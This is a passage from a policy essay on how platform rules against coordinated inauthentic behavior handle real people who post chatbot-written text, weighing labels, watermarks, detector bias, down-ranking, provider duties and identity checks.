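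Facebook has argued that text is poor evidence of coordinated inauthentic behavior. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the company found that deceptive operations reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and that real people unwittingly share memes the operations created. It therefore applies the label only when fake accounts are involved.

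That requirement leaves out real people who coordinate to do harm. Facebook employees acknowledged in an internal report on the movement to overturn the 2020 US election that "we have little policy around coordinated authentic harm". According to The Verge's *Facebook coordinated authentic inauthentic behavior moderation policy*, the company began extending its enforcement in September 2021 to real people who organise to harass users or get them banned. The extension still requires coordination, so it doesn't apply to strangers who use the same chatbot.

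Real people can also work for a deceptive operation without knowing it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used unwitting freelance social media managers in Africa. Meta's rules let it remove the people behind a network while leaving uninvolved people on its services. If a government secretly slanted a chatbot, the chatbot's users would have an even stronger claim to stay than the freelancers, who knew they were posting for a client.

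### Matters of degree

In her Slate essay, douek argues that the term has a more basic problem than uneven enforcement. "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree", she writes, and deciding how much of each is too much is a value judgment. Platforms present their rules as neutral because the rules apply to behavior rather than content. But she asks how many accounts make a network, how fake an account has to be, and whether hiding a financial tie is enough. Many people enjoyed the teenagers' prank with tickets to Trump's Tulsa rally, and she doubts that they would have felt the same if conspiracy theorists had done it to Joe Biden. She rejects an exception for good causes because people will never agree on which causes are good.

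Her examples all have an organiser. She didn't consider the crowd that a shared model can produce, in which nobody coordinates and authenticity is doubtful because the people are real but the model wrote some of their words. If authenticity is a matter of degree, a resident who writes with a chatbot is less authentic than one who writes alone. By the same measure, so is a politician who reads out a speechwriter's text, yet few people would call the politician's account inauthentic.

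A rule can set a fixed limit on something that comes in degrees, as speed limits do. Meta instead relies on facts that are closer to yes or no, such as whether an account is fake and who controls it, so it lets through cases like the Daily Wire pages. A limit based on similarity would catch those pages, but might also catch the residents. Supporters of a broader rule therefore need to show that they can tell the two apart, which looks difficult given the error rates of coordination detectors.

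The essay also criticises platforms for secrecy. They hold nearly all the information that would show whether an account is fake, and they say that publishing clearer standards would help people evade them. A campaign may adapt to a published threshold, but if the threshold is secret, ordinary users won't know that using a chatbot has brought them near it and can't adjust.

### Labels for text that a model wrote

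The most obvious change would be to label machine-written posts. Someone who reads twenty similar objections would then know why they are alike. Current labels mostly don't cover text. TikTok requires labels for realistic AI images, video and audio, but its definition of AI-generated content doesn't include text. It also doesn't require disclosure of a generic synthetic voice, so a video in which such a voice reads a chatbot's script may not need a label for the voice or the script. Reddit introduced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The label describes how an account is run, so it would not appear on a chatbot-written objection that a resident posts by hand.

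The European Union has gone further than the platforms. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can read. Tools that only help with standard editing, or don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt. People who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI text, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a resident who posts about the bypass doesn't have to label the post.

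The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. A provider can mark text by slightly favouring some words over others in a pattern that its own software can recognise. The mark survives copying but weakens as people edit or paraphrase, and short texts have too few words for the software to detect it reliably.

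Even a perfect mark would show only that a thousand posts came from the same model, not whether one operator or a thousand residents had sent them. It also wouldn't show what each person had asked the model to do. If a resident asked the chatbot to put her four reasons in order, her post would carry the same mark as one from a resident who asked it for an opinion.

If AI-generated text carries no mark, a platform has to rely on detectors or on users' honesty. Detectors make mistakes, and they make more of them on some groups' writing. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do much better, but a platform would need to check this before labelling people's posts.

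Honest labels also have drawbacks. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were less willing to believe or share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. A resident writing in her second language who admits to using a chatbot might therefore seem less credible than a fluent neighbour. A person with dyslexia, or one who can type only a few words at a time, could have to choose between accepting the label and explaining a disability to strangers. Since about two in five LinkedIn posts may already involve AI, the label might also become too common for readers to notice.

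A voluntary note, such as "my reasons, a chatbot's wording", could be more informative and less burdensome. Dishonest people would ignore it, but honest people could use it to explain why their wording resembles other people's. It would also be more useful than a plain "AI" badge to a reader who wants to know how many residents thought of the flooding themselves.

### Ranking similar posts lower

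Platforms can leave posts up but show them to fewer people. Under Meta's *Inauthentic sharing* policy, Facebook already does this when people or Pages artificially boost posts, for instance by spreading the same content at high rates through entities that only seem to be separate. The residents' posts don't fit that description, but a platform could drop the condition about coordination and discount any group of near-duplicates.

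Showing fewer repeated posts in a feed is appealing because nobody has to judge motives. It also makes the feed more pleasant to read and reduces what a campaign gains from volume.

Giving similar posts less weight could severely reduce the influence of real crowds. Suppose 1,000 residents post similar objections to a road with a chatbot's help, and 50 supporters write unaided posts that are all different. If the platform divides each post's weight by the number of posts in its group of similar posts, the 1,000 objections together count as one post, while the supporters' posts count as 50. If it divides by the square root of the group's size instead, the objections count as about 32, still fewer than the supporters' 50, although objectors outnumber supporters twenty to one.

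Whom a platform penalises depends on how it finds duplicates. Software that looks for identical strings of words would discount 1,000 people who signed a form letter but not 1,000 people who had a chatbot make the same argument, which gives organisers a reason to hand out prompts instead of letters. Software that compares meaning would treat both groups alike, but it would also discount people who independently hold a common opinion and express it plainly.

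If platforms gave less weight to posts in a chatbot style, second-language and disabled writers would lose most, because they are the least able to avoid that style. A fluent writer whose polished post reached nobody can rewrite it in an evening.

A platform could instead group similar posts, showing one and noting that 999 other accounts made a similar point. Readers would still see how many people made the point without having to read every version. The grouping software would need to avoid hiding a post that repeats the standard objections but adds something new in its last line, such as that ambulances use the lane.

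### Duties for companies that supply the words

A platform that offers its own drafting tool contributes to the resemblance between posts. It can also see, as no outside detector can, which posts began in the tool, which model wrote them and what hidden prompt the model received. It could stop its own detectors from treating the tool's phrases as a sign of coordination. It could also change the tool, for example so that it asks petitioners for their reasons before writing anything. Change.org's experience shows that one company can alter the text of a whole site by replacing a model.

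The case for requiring this is that nobody else can do it, and writers have no reason to, since each is satisfied with her own draft. One objection is that the records would show which users needed help, and a platform could misuse them or lose them in a breach. The duty would also miss text pasted in from a separate chatbot, and a strict version might lead platforms to remove their tools, so that users turn to chatbots the platforms know nothing about.

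Duties for model providers are harder to design. Providers could measure how similar their models' answers to political requests are and which side the answers favor, and publish the results. Providers can't offer a model with no slant, so a narrow ban on secretly instructing a model to promote a political side through its users is easier to justify than a neutrality requirement. Current platform rules don't clearly cover such instructions, because the provider doesn't control its users' accounts and the users aren't hiding anything. A platform can't easily discipline a company that has no account with it, so the ban would probably have to come from legislators.

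US law on fake reviews shows how a government can define authenticity by whether a real person had the experience described. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist, never used the product or misrepresent their experience. The ban expressly covers such reviews when they are AI-generated. A hotel guest who has a chatbot tidy up an account of her own stay doesn't break this rule, however much her review resembles others.

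In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could turn a brief request into a detailed review containing facts the user had never supplied. The final order barred Rytr from offering a service for generating reviews. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC set the order aside, deciding that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The disagreement was partly about whether a company is responsible for what people might do with its tool. The conduct the FTC described is still a good example of what a narrow duty could target, because a tool that adds a broken lift to a hotel guest's review, when the guest never mentioned one, changes the evidence as well as the style.

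### Checking that accounts belong to people

Identity checks are meant to confirm that a different person is behind each account. In March 2026, Reddit chose a limited version that asks for human verification only when an account shows signs of automation, such as writing or posting unusually fast.

Such a check would help a resident whom a detector has wrongly flagged, because she could pass it and keep posting. It is less useful against an operator who pays real people, as the Turning Point Action case shows.

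Verification burdens different users depending on what the platform asks for. Puzzles can shut out blind users, and requiring a phone number excludes people who share a phone. Requiring identity documents would put anonymous users at risk on sites where people discuss illness, abuse or their employers. Writing speed is a doubtful signal, because someone who dictates a post or pastes in a draft from another program will seem to have written it instantly. A platform that checks only suspicious accounts spares most users, but people who use assistive software may be among those it checks most often.

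### Leaving the definitions as they are

The case for leaving the rules unchanged is fairly strong. The main rules at Meta, X and TikTok already target people who hide their identity, control several accounts or coordinate in secret, and the residents do none of these things. Extending the rules to posts that resemble each other would punish people for using a legal product that some of the same companies sell. No study has found platforms removing large numbers of people merely because they used the same chatbot, although nobody has looked systematically.

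The weakness of that position is that software applies the rules long before anyone reads the definitions, and it can apply terms like "nearly identical" broadly. X and other platforms could partly fix this by adding a sentence stating that similarity between posts from separately controlled accounts is not a violation on its own. Campaigns would try to use that sentence as a defence, but a platform could still treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and act if it found common control, fake identities or a hidden organiser.

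European users already have some protection. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility, except for deceptive high-volume commercial content. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain, and may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. The largest must assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including risks from "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services. This last duty pushes them to find more campaigns, while the duties to give reasons and handle complaints create more work for them when they mistakenly act against unconnected users.

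Outsiders can't yet tell how those pressures balance. François and douek recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* how platforms began publishing regular reports about influence operations after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. The reports describe the networks a company removed. A platform could also publish how many accounts its software flagged as coordinated and its staff then cleared, and how many of those accounts had used the platform's own drafting tool.
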